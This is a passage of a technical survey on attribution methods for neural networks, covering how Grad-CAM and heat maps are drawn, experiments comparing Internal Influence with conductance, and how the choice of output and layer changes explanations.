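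For VGG16, the result is a grid of 14 by 14 cells, each corresponding to a block of 16 by 16 pixels. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the last step as upsampling this grid to the size of the image. A common method is bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between neighbouring cells with weighted averages. The enlarged map has smooth outlines but no more detail than the grid. A bright cell also shows only roughly which pixels contributed to it, because a unit in the last convolutional layer of VGG16 has a receptive field 196 pixels wide.

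Given a photograph of a sports car, Grad-CAM would add together the feature maps that respond to the wheels, side and roof, and would probably highlight most of the car. Leino and colleagues similarly say that Grad-CAM locates a whole class in the image, while their method can isolate simpler components.

A map of the whole class is useful when a photograph contains several objects. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog in which Grad-CAM highlights whichever animal they ask about. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative values on the way back through the network, gives nearly identical pictures for the two animals.

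They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in ImageNet photographs. When only the network's first answer counted, the error rate for VGG16 was 56.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.1% with plain gradient maps. Like the earlier localisation contest, this test measures how well a map finds objects, not what the network used.

Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse map can show where the cat is without showing why the network called it a "tiger cat". They therefore multiply the enlarged map by a guided backpropagation map, and the combined picture shows details such as stripes and pointed ears. The two-step route instead gets its detail from units in an earlier layer, but it requires a separate picture for each unit.

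### Merging colours and dropping signs

A program converts each pixel's scores into colours or brightness. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found this conversion "surprisingly nuanced" and noted that it can strongly affect the impression a map gives.

A colour image has three scores per pixel, and most displays need one. Suppose a pixel scores 4 for red, −3 for green and −1 for blue. Captum's drawing code adds the three and gets 0. TruLens's masking tool averages them by default and also gets 0. Simonyan and colleagues' plain gradient map keeps the largest absolute value, which is 4. All three calculations are legitimate, but they measure different things. The sum of 0 means that brightening the whole pixel slightly would leave the output unchanged. The 4 means that the output is sensitive to the pixel's red value, which neither library's picture would show.

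The next choice is how to display negative scores. By default, Captum draws absolute values, so scores of 5 and −5 look the same. The masking tool in TruLens shows only positive scores, so the pixel with −5 is not highlighted. Captum can also draw the two signs in different colours, and Google Cloud's *Configure feature-based visualization settings* describes a similar option for Google Cloud's explanation maps.

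A pixel with a negative gradient can still support the class. As Smilkov and colleagues explain, a white ball on a dark background can have positive gradients because brightening the ball makes it stand out more, while a dark ball on a bright background can have negative ones. Showing only positive influence could hide the dark ball even if the classifier relied on it. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer pictures by using absolute values on ImageNet, where objects come in many colours, but they consider the sign informative for a dataset of handwritten digits that are always white.

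Taking absolute values has a drawback too. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, warn that without signs, the maps for two very different networks can look alike. They recommend first showing experts both signs, then hiding the negative scores only if they prove mostly redundant. In their example, a photograph of a fireboat, negative scores always appeared alongside positive ones. They suggest that such pairs lie on either side of an edge that the network detects.

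### Blurring

Many programs blur the scores before drawing them. A Gaussian blur replaces each score with a weighted average of the scores around it, with weights that fall off with distance along a bell curve. The TruLens documentation gives a default blur radius of 5 for masks and 10 for heat maps, and recommends blurring to focus on regions instead of single pixels.

The blur has a large effect. Suppose one pixel scores 100 and all the others score 0. If the radius is the standard deviation of the bell curve, a radius of 5 lowers that pixel's score to about 0.64 and raises the score of a pixel five places away to about 0.39. When the program stretches the scores to the full range of brightness, the single pixel becomes a round patch about 12 pixels wide at half brightness, even though all the other pixels in the patch originally scored 0. With a radius of 10, the patch is about 24 pixels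 wide.

The order of blurring and taking absolute values also matters. If neighbouring pixels on either side of an edge score 5 and −5 and the program blurs first, the scores largely cancel and the edge may vanish from the map. If the program takes absolute values first, both pixels score 5 and the blur turns the edge into a bright band.

By default, TruLens draws the heat map as a half-transparent layer of rainbow colours over the photograph, which its documentation compares to Grad-CAM's presentation. The two can look very similar, but the soft patches in Grad-CAM come from enlarging a 14 by 14 grid, while those in TruLens can come from blurring scores computed for each pixel.

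### Scaling each image separately

A score doesn't correspond to a particular brightness, so a program usually divides the scores by a large score from the same image. This can make weak scores in one image look as bright as strong scores in another. In the following example, the scores for photograph A are 100 times as large as those for photograph B.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
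|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, photograph A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Scores, photograph B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Brightness drawn, A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Brightness drawn, B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The two maps are identical, so a reader can compare pixels within one map but cannot tell that the output for photograph A is far more sensitive. Dividing both sets of scores by 4 would preserve the difference, and the map for photograph B would be almost blank.

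Captum scales each image in this way. If the number it divides by is below 0.00001, it warns that the picture may be misleading but still draws it. Photograph B would not trigger the warning. The optional colour bar does not show how small the original scores were, because it shows the scale after the division, which always runs from 0 to 1 for absolute values.

A few extreme scores cause the opposite problem, because dividing by the largest score makes everything else too dark to see. In the fireboat example, Sundararajan and colleagues computed Integrated Gradients for a GoogLeNet network and gave the highest score full brightness. The picture showed the jets of water on the left but not the jets on the right or the structure of the boat. It looked much like a picture of only the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held 7.7% of the total attribution. Across 63 images of about a million pixels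 each, around 150,000 pixels must be visible to account for 80% of the total.

The usual remedy is to cap the highest scores. Sundararajan and colleagues capped the fireboat scores at the 99th percentile. Among the pixels that together held 75% of the attribution, this raised the brightness of the faintest from about 10 out of 255, which looks black, to about 50. The drawback is that the top 1% of pixels all look equally important.

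Captum also limits extreme scores by default, but it caps the top scores that together make up 2% of the total score, whereas a percentile cap affects a fixed share of the pixels. Suppose 5 pixels out of 1,000 score 100 and the others score 1. A cap at the 99th percentile lowers the 5 high scores to 1, so every pixel is equally bright. Captum's rule leaves the 5 scores at 100, because each accounts for more than 2% of the total. The other 995 pixels get 1% of full brightness, so the map shows five dots on an almost blank background.

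### Masking by percentile

A mask leaves part of the photograph clear and dims the rest. TruLens has a default threshold of 0.5, so it dims every pixel whose score is at or below the 50th percentile. Dimmed pixels have an opacity of 20%.

If ten pixels have scores from 1 to 10, the five with scores from 6 to 10 stay clear. Dividing all the scores by 1,000 leaves the same five clear, because a percentile depends only on the order of the scores. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the default leaves 25,088 pixels clear if there are no ties at the cut-off. The user fixes this number in advance, so the size of the clear area doesn't show how much of the image the classifier used.

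The setting that shows only positive scores can shrink the clear area. If 60% of the scores are negative and the program sets them to zero before finding the percentile, the cut-off is zero and only the remaining 40% of the pixels stay clear. The number of clear pixels then depends on how many scores are positive, but still not on how large they are.

Blurring makes such a mask more convincing than it should be. Random scores would also leave about half of the image clear, and blurring would turn the clear pixels into smooth patches that a reader could mistake for regions the network used. A fixed cut-off, such as a score of 1, would partly avoid this problem, because an image with only weak scores would be dark throughout. But the user would have to know which scores are large for that network and output.

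### Black pixels and multiplication

One way to draw a highlight map is to multiply the photograph by the scores, as Leino and colleagues do for the sports car. Captum offers a similar display that multiplies each pixel by its scaled score. A black pixel has the value 0, so it stays black even if it has the highest score in the image. A pixel with a brightness of 0.9 and a score of 0.2 gets a brightness of 0.18, so it looks more important than the black one. In the picture of the car's wheel, black rubber could not have shown up even if the unit depended on it heavily.

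The same problem arises earlier if the program computes the scores by multiplying the gradients by the pixel values. Smilkov and colleagues give the example of a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the ball's pixels all score 0, and no choice of colours can recover the lost information. Some networks take images with an average colour already subtracted. For these, 0 stands for that average, so pixels of that colour score 0 instead.

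Multiplication also adds detail that the scores do not contain. If every pixel has the same score, the product is a copy of the photograph, with all its edges. Smilkov and colleagues observe that multiplied maps tend to look sharper, but that it can be unclear how much of the sharpness comes from the photograph. They still see a reason to multiply when the aim is to divide the total score among the pixels, since in a linear model a pixel's contribution is its weight times its value.

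A coloured overlay adds colour instead of multiplying, so it can highlight a black pixel if the score is not zero. Captum can also use the score as the pixel's opacity. Against a white background, black pixels with high scores then stay black and those with low scores fade, but white pixels are invisible whatever their scores. Sundararajan and colleagues avoid both problems by drawing borders around the regions with the highest total scores, which leaves the photograph uncovered.

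### The same scores in different drawings

Sundararajan and colleagues tested how much the way scores are drawn matters to experts. Five ophthalmologists assessed photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, with two doctors judging each photograph. They then compared two maps for each photograph, both made with the same Integrated Gradients scores from a network trained to detect the disease.

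Sundararajan and colleagues had doctors compare two maps of the scores for 87 photographs. One map showed the scores without a cap. The other capped them at the 95th percentile and set those below the 30th to zero. The doctors preferred the uncapped map about twice as often as the capped one. They reported that the uncapped map missed important features more often, but that the capped map highlighted irrelevant ones more often. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that their cap had probably been too aggressive.

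They also describe one photograph in which the uncapped map missed many small haemorrhages and both doctors preferred the capped version. A reader who saw only this photograph would have misjudged the doctors' overall preference, which is a good reason to be cautious about other selected pictures, including the sports car.

For another 51 photographs, the doctors compared the capped map with outlines and preferred the outlines, again by about two to one. When they didn't prefer the outlines, it was usually because the outlines had missed something important. The experiment measured which map the doctors found more helpful, not whether either map improved their diagnoses or reflected what the network had used. But since the maps showed identical scores, the differences in what the doctors saw as missing or irrelevant must have come from how the scores were drawn.

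## Does Internal Influence find the parts of the network that matter?

The axioms lead to the average gradient, but they don't guarantee that the units with the highest scores do anything important in a real classifier. The usual check is ablation, which means switching a unit off and measuring how the output changes. If a ranking is good, switching off its top units should damage the answer much more than switching off others. Leino and colleagues ran such tests with encouraging results. Within months, Dhamdhere and colleagues published tests in which Internal Influence did badly.

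### Switching off units in VGG16

Leino and colleagues used VGG16 and five randomly chosen ImageNet classes. They cut the network at its first fully connected layer, which has 4,096 units, and ranked the units by influence. They then set the units to zero, starting with the most influential, and recorded the network's output for the predicted class as they went. They scaled this output so that 1 was the average for an intact image and 0 was the average for an input of zeros.

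Leino and colleagues ranked units by influence in two ways. For the individual ranking, they computed the influences separately for each image, so each had its own order. For the mean ranking, they averaged the influences over the images of a class and used the same order for all of them. The shared order worked about as well as the individual ones, with a very small gap between the two curves, as we would expect if the network relies on the same few units for every photograph of a class. They also removed pixels in the order of their Integrated Gradients attributions, and the shared order did worse in that test, as expected.

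The small gap is good evidence that influential units generalise across a class. The evidence would be stronger if the average and the test had used different photographs, but the paper does not mention such a split.

Leino and colleagues also found that the output fell more steeply when they removed units than when they removed pixels, which they take as a sign that the units stand for highly relevant concepts. This comparison is less convincing, because removing a share of the pixels is not like removing the same share of the units. One per cent of the layer is 41 units, each of which depends on the whole image, and everything that VGG16 computes has to pass through the layer's 4,096 units. One per cent of the input is about 1,500 colour values, and neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. They also scored the units and pixels with different methods, so the comparison can't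 show that influence is a better measure than Integrated Gradients.

### Classifiers built from a few units

To test the measure itself, one has to rank the same units in different ways. Leino and colleagues did this in their next experiment, in which they asked whether a small set of units is enough to recognise a class. For a class such as "chainsaw", they kept the units with the largest positive influence on the class output and the units with the strongest negative influence, and set the rest of the layer to zero:

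output = g(h(x) × M)

M is a list with a 1 for each unit the researchers kept and a 0 for each unit they didn't keep. They then reduced the network's 1,000 possible answers to two, "chainsaw" and "not chainsaw".

The researchers call the result an expert if it has better recall than the full network and comparable or better precision. Recall is the share of chainsaw photographs that the classifier recognises, and precision is the share of photographs it labels "chainsaw" that show one. They tried many combinations of positive and negative units and selected the one with the best recall. For comparison, they built other classifiers from the units with the highest average activation.

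| Class | Recall, full network | Recall, units chosen by influence | Recall, units chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | .14 | .71 | .21 |
| Bonnet | .62 | .92 | .77 |
| Park bench | .52 | .71 | .63 |
| Sloth bear | .36 | .75 | .44 |
| Pelican | .65 | .95 | .79 |

Precision was 1.0 in every case. The best experts chosen by influence used less than a quarter of the layer, and as few as 1% of the units were enough to match the full network. When units were chosen by activation, at least half of them were needed to match the full network, and classifiers with close to 1% of the units recognised no photographs of their class. Influence worked clearly better in all five classes, which supports the earlier point that a unit can be very active without contributing to the answer.

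The rise in recall is harder to interpret. Leino and colleagues describe the units they kept as the "essence" of a class, but recall could also rise because switching off the other units removes evidence for rival classes. A chainsaw photograph that the full network narrowly mislabelled could then be classified correctly. The negative units presumably keep the expert from labelling too many other photographs as chainsaws. The perfect precision is consistent with that, although the paper does not state how many photographs of other classes the test included, and a precision of 1.0 is easier to reach with few of them.

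The experiment also covers only five of the 1,000 classes, which is a small sample. The paper does not mention using separate photographs to choose the number of units and to measure recall, and it does not include a comparison with randomly chosen units. Activation is a weak baseline because a unit's value after a ReLU is never negative, so it can't indicate which units count against a class.

### Conductance and completeness

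Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed a stronger competitor, conductance. It gives the negative sign they wanted in the case described earlier, where a unit computes y = −x and the score falls to −1. Influence is +1 in that case because it measures only how the unit affects the score, not how the input affects the unit.

Conductance covers both. It is the part of a pixel's Integrated Gradients attribution that passes through a given unit:

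conductance of unit y for pixel i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂x_i at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

Internal Influence averages the gradient ∂F/∂y. Conductance multiplies this gradient by the rate at which the unit responds to the pixel and by the pixel's distance from its baseline value. A unit's total conductance is the sum over all pixels. The example has one input, which moves by 1, so the conductance is 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1, the same as the change in the score.

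This agreement is an instance of completeness, which means that the conductances of all the units in a layer add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. The chain rule gives the gradient of the output with respect to a pixel as the sum of ∂F/∂y × ∂y/∂x_i over the units in the layer. Adding up the conductances of all units for one pixel therefore gives that pixel's Integrated Gradients attribution, and these attributions add up to the change in output. Sarpong and Commey point out that this holds in every layer without special rules for different kinds of layer.

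In the worked example with two pixels, a unit y = x₁ + x₂ and a score of min(y, 1), the influence of y was 0.5 on the path from black to white. Its conductance is 1, which matches the rise in the score from 0 to 1. Each pixel contributes 0.5, because the pixel moves by 1, the unit responds to it at a rate of 1, and the score responds to the unit over half of the path. If we multiply the unit by 10 and divide by 10 in the next step, its influence drops to 0.05, as before, but its conductance is still 1, because the unit responds ten times as strongly to the pixels while the score responds a tenth as strongly to the unit.

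Dhamdhere and colleagues use nearly the same example, with y = 2x and a cap at 1. They print the cap as max(y, 1) but must mean min(y, 1), because only min(y, 1) has the gradient of 0 that they give at x = 1.

### Multiplying by the activation

Multiplying the unit's gradient at the image by its activation takes less computation and still accounts for the unit's value. Researchers often use this product to measure importance, but it has the same saturation problem as the gradient. In the worked example, the gradient at the white image is 0, so the product is also 0.

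The product can also be too large. Suppose a unit passes on its input, y = x, and the score is max(y − 1, 0). For an input of 1.1 and a baseline of 0, the score is only 0.1, but the gradient is 1, so the product is 1.1. The conductance is 0.1, because the gradient is 0 until y passes 1. Dhamdhere and colleagues raised this objection using an input slightly below 1, but the gradient and the product would both be 0 there, so the example works only for inputs above 1. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) also notes that the product tends to fluctuate noisily when it is computed from a single input.

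### Ablation on 100 photographs

Dhamdhere and colleagues compared conductance, activation, gradient times activation and the path version of Internal Influence on a GoogLeNet network trained on ImageNet. They scored each filter by adding up the scores of the units in its feature map. For each measure and each of 100 photographs, they took the ten highest-scoring filters, switched them off one at a time and recorded how far the class score fell.

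The correlation between a filter's score and the fall in the class score was 0.92 for gradient times activation, 0.79 for conductance, 0.487 for Internal Influence and 0.07 for activation.

The test favours gradient times activation, as Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge. Switching a unit off changes its value from y to 0. If the score S depends on y roughly linearly, the fall is

S(y) − S(0) ≈ y × ∂S/∂y

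and the right-hand side is gradient times activation. A correlation of 0.92 therefore mostly means that the network behaved almost linearly when a single filter went missing.

For the same reason, the test puts Internal Influence at a disadvantage. Suppose two units have equal gradients, but one has an activation of 10 and the other 0.1. Switching off the first changes the output about 100 times as much, yet both have the same influence. If the test instead raised each unit by the same tiny amount, the gradient at the image would predict the effects almost perfectly, and gradient times activation would do worse. The gap between 0.79 and 0.487 is therefore weak evidence against influence as a measure of sensitivity.

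A second test is stronger evidence against Internal Influence. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off filters together, starting with those with the highest conductance, until the network changed its answer. This took 3.7 filters on average. Only 3 of the 100 photographs needed more than ten, and the maximum was 16. When they instead switched off the ten filters with the highest influence, the answer changed for only 5 photographs. Someone studying those ten filters to explain the network's answer would therefore usually be studying filters the network didn't need to give that answer.

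This seems to contradict the steep removal curves of Leino and colleagues, but differences between the experiments could explain it. Leino and colleagues ranked units within one layer, where activations are likely to be on a similar scale, and removed a percentage of them at a time. The later test chose ten filters, or 0.2%, from 5,484 across nine layers. Activations can be much larger in one layer than in another, and influence depends on this scale, so filters with tiny activations and large gradients could rank highest. Neither group ran the other's test, so we don't know how well influence would do on the 100 photographs if filters were ranked within one layer.

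Internal Influence did even worse on text. Dhamdhere and colleagues repeated the first test on a network that judges whether reviews are positive or negative, using 100 sentences. The correlation with the effect of ablation was 0.88 for conductance and −0.43 for Internal Influence. They explain that influence leaves out a factor, the numbers that represent the words, which were mostly negative in this network. With photographs and a black baseline, the corresponding factor is a pixel's distance from the baseline, which can't be negative. That may be why influence did better on ImageNet, and it suggests that the text result shouldn't be applied to image classifiers.

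### Picking filters that tell classes apart

Dhamdhere and colleagues also tested the measures without switching anything off. They took four sets of five ImageNet classes. One set contained dog breeds, one contained types of water vessel, and two contained random classes. Each class had about 50 photographs, 30 for training and 20 for testing. They used each measure to pick the filters with the highest totals for any of the five classes, then trained a simple linear classifier to predict the class from those filters alone. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The table gives the percentage accuracy over all four sets.

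| Measure | 5 filters | 10 filters | 15 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 55.81 | 60.45 |
| Internal Influence | 48.50 | 62.23 | 71.37 | 72.50 |
| Gradient times activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 79.74 | 84.39 |
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 85.99 | 87.79 |

Overall, conductance was ahead of influence at every number of filters, by a wide margin with 5 and a narrow one with 20. The ranking was less consistent within individual sets. For water vessels with 15 filters, influence reached 71.95% and conductance 70.73%, a difference of about one photograph.

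This comparison is fairer to influence than the ablation test, though not entirely neutral. The linear classifier's only inputs are the filters' activations, so a filter that is barely active on these photographs is useless to it, however strongly the class score would respond if the filter became active. Yet activation alone came last, apparently because a good filter for this task must both respond to the class and affect the class score. Only conductance and gradient times activation take both into account.

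### The reply of Leino and colleagues

In the published version of their paper, Leino and colleagues answer the objection about the unit with the wrong sign. They argue that the objection assumes completeness, which there is no reason to demand of a measure of influence. Completeness suits attribution, which divides up a total, but sensitivities are not shares of a total. For the earlier score 2 + 3L + R, the sensitivities always add up to 4, while the change in score from a black image can be anything between 0 and 4.

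Leino and colleagues add that even measures of credit do not always satisfy completeness. They cite Straffin's analysis of two well-known indices of voting power, only one of which satisfies it. Straffin proved that the right choice of index depends on how independent the voters are of one another. Leino and colleagues suspect that influence and attribution will both prove useful, and leave the question of which suits which application to later work.

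The reply defends the definition convincingly, but it addresses only the counterintuitive examples, not the 5 photographs out of 100. Leino and colleagues had also tested their own measure by setting units to zero, which measures what a unit contributes at its present value. A measure that includes the size of the unit's change should do better on this test, and in the experiments it did. Influence is the right choice for predicting what would happen if a unit became slightly more active, but there is better evidence for using conductance to find the units behind a particular answer.

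### Conductance as a path integral in the hidden layer

The original formula for conductance is slow to compute because it requires the response of every unit to every pixel, so Dhamdhere and colleagues limited their test to 100 photographs. *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* (Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje, 2018) removed this difficulty with a short proof.

Along the straight path, pixel i has the value x′_i + α(x_i − x′_i). The factor x_i − x′_i is therefore the rate dx_i/dα at which the pixel changes as α grows. Moving it inside the integral and adding up the pixels gives

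conductance of y = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × [sum over i of ∂y/∂x_i × dx_i/dα] dα

By the chain rule, the sum in brackets is the rate at which the unit itself changes along the path. The pixels drop out of the formula:

conductance of y = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂y × dy/dα dα

This is a path integral at the hidden layer. It has the same form as Integrated Gradients, with the unit in place of a pixel, but the units follow whatever curve the network produces instead of a straight line. To compute it, a program passes n images from the path through the network, multiplies the unit's gradient at each image by the change in the unit since the previous one, and adds up the results. In the worked example with five steps, y takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The gradient is 1 for the first two and 0 for the rest, so the sum is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. With 99 steps it is 0.99, close to the exact value of 1.

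The short formula also shows that conductance gives more weight to the parts of the path where the unit is changing quickly, while Internal Influence gives every part the same weight. If the unit changes at a steady rate, conductance is the influence times the unit's total change, which is 0.5 × 2 = 1 in the worked example.

The shortcut can fail for a unit that changes unevenly. Suppose a unit rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the path and falls back to 0 over the second, and the score's gradient with respect to the unit is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. The influence is 0.5 and the total change is 0, so their product is 0, but the conductance is 1. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that a unit can reverse direction in this way, whereas a pixel on a straight line cannot. It is debatable whether 1 is the better answer, because the unit has the same value for the image as for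 the baseline.

Shrikumar and colleagues tested the short formula on a network that recognises handwritten digits. They took the 10% of units whose values differed most from their values for a black image, reset them to the black-image values, and compared the actual change in the output with the change the scores predicted. In the first convolutional layer, the average error was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for a single gradient multiplied by the unit's change; in the second, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. Averaging along the path made no practical difference, although they warn that a single gradient will do worse where the network saturates.

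DeepLIFT, an earlier method by Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, had lower errors, 422.2 and 145.7, and took 15 seconds rather than 564. It carries differences from the baseline back through the network by fixed rules, so it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. Shrikumar and colleagues repeat the criticism that Internal Influence ignores the scale of the units, but they did not include Internal Influence in this test.

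### Where conductance finds little

Lundstrom and colleagues ranked units in ResNet-152, a deeper image classifier, by their average conductance over the training images and set them to zero in different orders. In a convolutional layer, removing the highest-ranked units first quickly ruined the network's accuracy, while removing the lowest-ranked first did less harm than removing units in a random order. In the second-to-last layer, the order hardly mattered. They suggest that importance is spread evenly over that layer because it has to serve 1,000 classes.

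When they removed the units with the highest conductance for lemons alone, the network soon stopped recognising lemons, in both layers. So a unit can be essential for one class but unremarkable on average, which fits Leino and colleagues' choice to average over one class at a time.

A unit can also matter for only part of a photograph. To measure this, Lundstrom and colleagues added up a unit's conductance over only the pixels in a chosen patch. In a picture of two traffic lights, they drew a box around the right-hand one and removed the 1% of units in a convolutional layer that ranked highest for the box. The Integrated Gradients map shifted to the left-hand light, and the network's confidence rose slightly, from 0.981 to 0.996. This is only one photograph, but it shows that units can rank highly for part of an image without being necessary for the network's answer.

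### Later comparisons

The next direct comparison between Internal Influence and conductance was also on text. Lu and colleagues, who include Anupam Datta, a co-author of the 2018 paper, used each measure to pick a few nodes in every layer of BERT. They set all the other nodes to zero and measured how often the model still answered correctly on seven tasks with two possible answers each. Accuracy ranged from 71% to 95% with conductance, from 49% to 71% with Internal Influence, and from 52% to 60% with random nodes. Internal Influence clearly beat the random choice on only three of the seven tasks.

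Lu and colleagues had expected conductance to do well, because their own method reduces to it when only one internal node is involved. Zeroing the remaining nodes also has the same problem as in 2018, because it favors measures that take a node's size into account. Even so, influence did poorly in a test run by a group that had good reason to test it fairly.

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare the path version of Internal Influence, by itself, with conductance, but some tests close relatives. In *NeurFlow* (2025), which scores the connections between units, Integrated Gradients did better than the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, both of which are special cases of the 2018 definition. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) includes a score based only on the size of the gradient, which amounts to Internal Influence for a single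 input without its sign. Activation times gradient did best, with a coverage of 9.94% on the paper's own measure. The gradient alone did less well, but far better than activation alone, which stayed below 3%. The three scores ranked in the same order in the 2018 feature-selection table.

Conductance has not become the standard either. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) call it "arguably the most principled" way to extend Integrated Gradients to hidden units, and regret that recent benchmarks leave it out. Many researchers instead use IG-inputs, which averages the gradient along the path, as the path version of Internal Influence does, and then multiplies the result by the unit's total change, the factor that Internal Influence leaves out. IG-inputs agrees with conductance whenever the unit changes at a steady rate along the path.

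Arora and colleagues report how well such methods found the connections in the language model Llama 3.1 that produce a given behaviour. A random choice of connections has an error of 0.74. IG-inputs had an average error of 0.10 over five tasks, and a single gradient times the change had 0.08. As with the handwritten digits, multiplying by the change seems to matter more than averaging along a path, though neither test included the average without the multiplication.

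*FlyHack* (2026), a study of an artificial model of a fly's visual system, helps to explain why these experiments are hard to compare. Researchers can set a component to zero, to its average value or to its value for another input. These are different interventions, and an attribution method can predict the size of the effect only when its baseline matches the intervention. The rankings were more robust, with the important connections near the top for all three baselines. Conductance with a black baseline predicts what happens when a unit takes the value it has for a black image, which is how Shrikumar and colleagues tested it. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched their filters off completely, which may be a different intervention because a filter can still be active when the image is black.

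## Which settings change the explanation?

A user of Internal Influence chooses the output, the layer, the images to average over, the baseline and the number of steps. Each choice can change which pixels or units score highest, even before the user applies the drawing settings described earlier.

### Class score, probability or difference

The explained output is usually a class score, a class probability or the difference between two class scores. The simplest case is a classifier with two classes, whose scores are S₁ and S₂. If D is the difference S₁ − S₂, the softmax gives the first class the probability

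p = exp(S₁) / [exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)] = 1 / [1 + exp(−D)]

The probability depends only on D, and its derivative is

dp/dD = exp(−D) / [1 + exp(−D)]² = p(1 − p)

By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to any pixel or unit x is

∂p/∂x = p(1 − p) × ∂(S₁ − S₂)/∂x

The gradient of the probability is 0.25 times the gradient of the score difference when p is 0.5, and 0.0099 times when p is 0.99. For a single image, this factor is the same for every pixel, so the two maps look identical when scaled to full brightness.

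The factor does matter in an average over several images, because it gives them unequal weights. Suppose a network gives "sports car" a probability of 99% in one photograph and 50% in another. In the first photograph, the score difference has a gradient of 4 for a wheel unit and 0 for a roof unit. In the second, the gradients are 0 and 1. On average, the wheel unit has more influence on the score difference (2 against 0.5), but the roof unit has more influence on the probability (about 0.13 against 0.02).

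Leino and colleagues use softmax outputs, so their class averages give the most weight to photographs about which the network was undecided. Their comparison of "sports car" with "convertible" also uses the difference between two probabilities rather than between two class scores. With only two classes, that difference is 2p − 1, where p is the probability of the first class, and its gradient also shrinks as the network becomes more certain.

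For more than two classes, Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the gradient of the probability from the gradients of all the class scores. Their result can be rearranged as

∂p_c/∂x = p_c(1 − p_c) × [∂S_c/∂x − weighted average of ∂S_s/∂x over the other classes s]

The weights are the other classes' probabilities, rescaled to add up to 1. In the earlier example, where the probabilities were about 73% for "sports car", 27% for "convertible" and 0.5% for "minivan", "convertible" gets 98% of the weight. Explaining the probability therefore mainly compares the class with its most probable alternatives.

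A unit that raises every class score by the same amount can have a large influence on each score but has none on the probability. Lerma and Lucas see this as a reason to use the probability. They also note that a network usually learns by minimising −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class, so the gradient of p captures a unit's whole effect on that loss, while the gradient of one class score does not. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020), discussed in a later section, points out that a class-score map can even change while every probability stays the same. Lerma and Lucas still recommend class scores for methods such as Grad-CAM, because the probability's gradient almost vanishes when the network is confident, and probabilities for methods that average along a path.

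The experimental evidence doesn't fully support this advice. In *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), explaining class scores gave better localisation for both plain gradient methods and path methods. But Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, got better results from the weighted comparison of classes that Wang and Wang proposed in 2022.

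Eriksson and colleagues used a VGG16 bird-species classifier on photographs for which its second choice had a probability above 10%. They made Grad-CAM maps for the second choice, kept only the regions with positive scores and blurred the rest. Before blurring, the second choice had on average 29% of the top two classes' combined probability. This share rose to 46% with maps of the class score and to 76% with maps of the weighted comparison. The test favours the weighted comparison because that output describes the balance between two classes, which is what the test measures. The result confirms that the choice of output has a large effect, but does not show that one output is better for every purpose.

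The class-score maps for a photograph's top two species looked very similar, while the weighted comparison gave nearly complementary maps. A class-score map is therefore a poor choice for a question such as "why this species and not that one?" For this reason, *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) explains the difference between two class scores. It can also average the results over only the photographs that the network confuses.

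### Early and late layers

In a convolutional network, maps of early units can show fine detail, while maps of late units are coarser but can show larger parts of an object. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) computed gradient maps at several layers and found that they became smoother with depth, because deeper layers have smaller grids. The maps highlighted the same object until the last convolutional layer, where the highlights spread over more of the image.

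The layer also determines how much of the network's computation the gradient describes. In VGG16, each class score is a weighted sum of the 4,096 units in the layer below it, so a unit's influence on the score is its weight, whichever images the user averages over. Internal Influence would rank these units for "sports car" in the same order for a photograph of a car as for one of a dog. This layer can show what the network associates with a class, but not what it used in a particular photograph. To tell the photographs apart, the user needs an earlier layer or a measure, such as conductance, that takes the unit's value into account.

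Moving to a layer just one step away can also change the explanation. *CASE* (2025) compared maps from the last convolution in DenseNet-201, a convolutional network, with maps from a later normalisation layer. The maps distinguished classes less consistently at the normalisation layer, where nearly all the channels were active.

The best layer depends on the test. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), almost all attribution methods did especially well at layer 14 in a test that removes pixels in the order of their scores. But maps from later layers changed least when the image changed slightly. These results come from methods other than Internal Influence, so its best layers may be different.

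### Vision transformers

A vision transformer divides the image into patches instead of sliding filters across it. The standard model ViT-B/16 cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and represents each patch by a token, a list of 768 numbers. It also adds a class token, from which it computes the class scores. To draw a map from a layer's units, a program typically drops the class token, arranges the other tokens in a 14 by 14 grid and enlarges the grid, as *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) describes.

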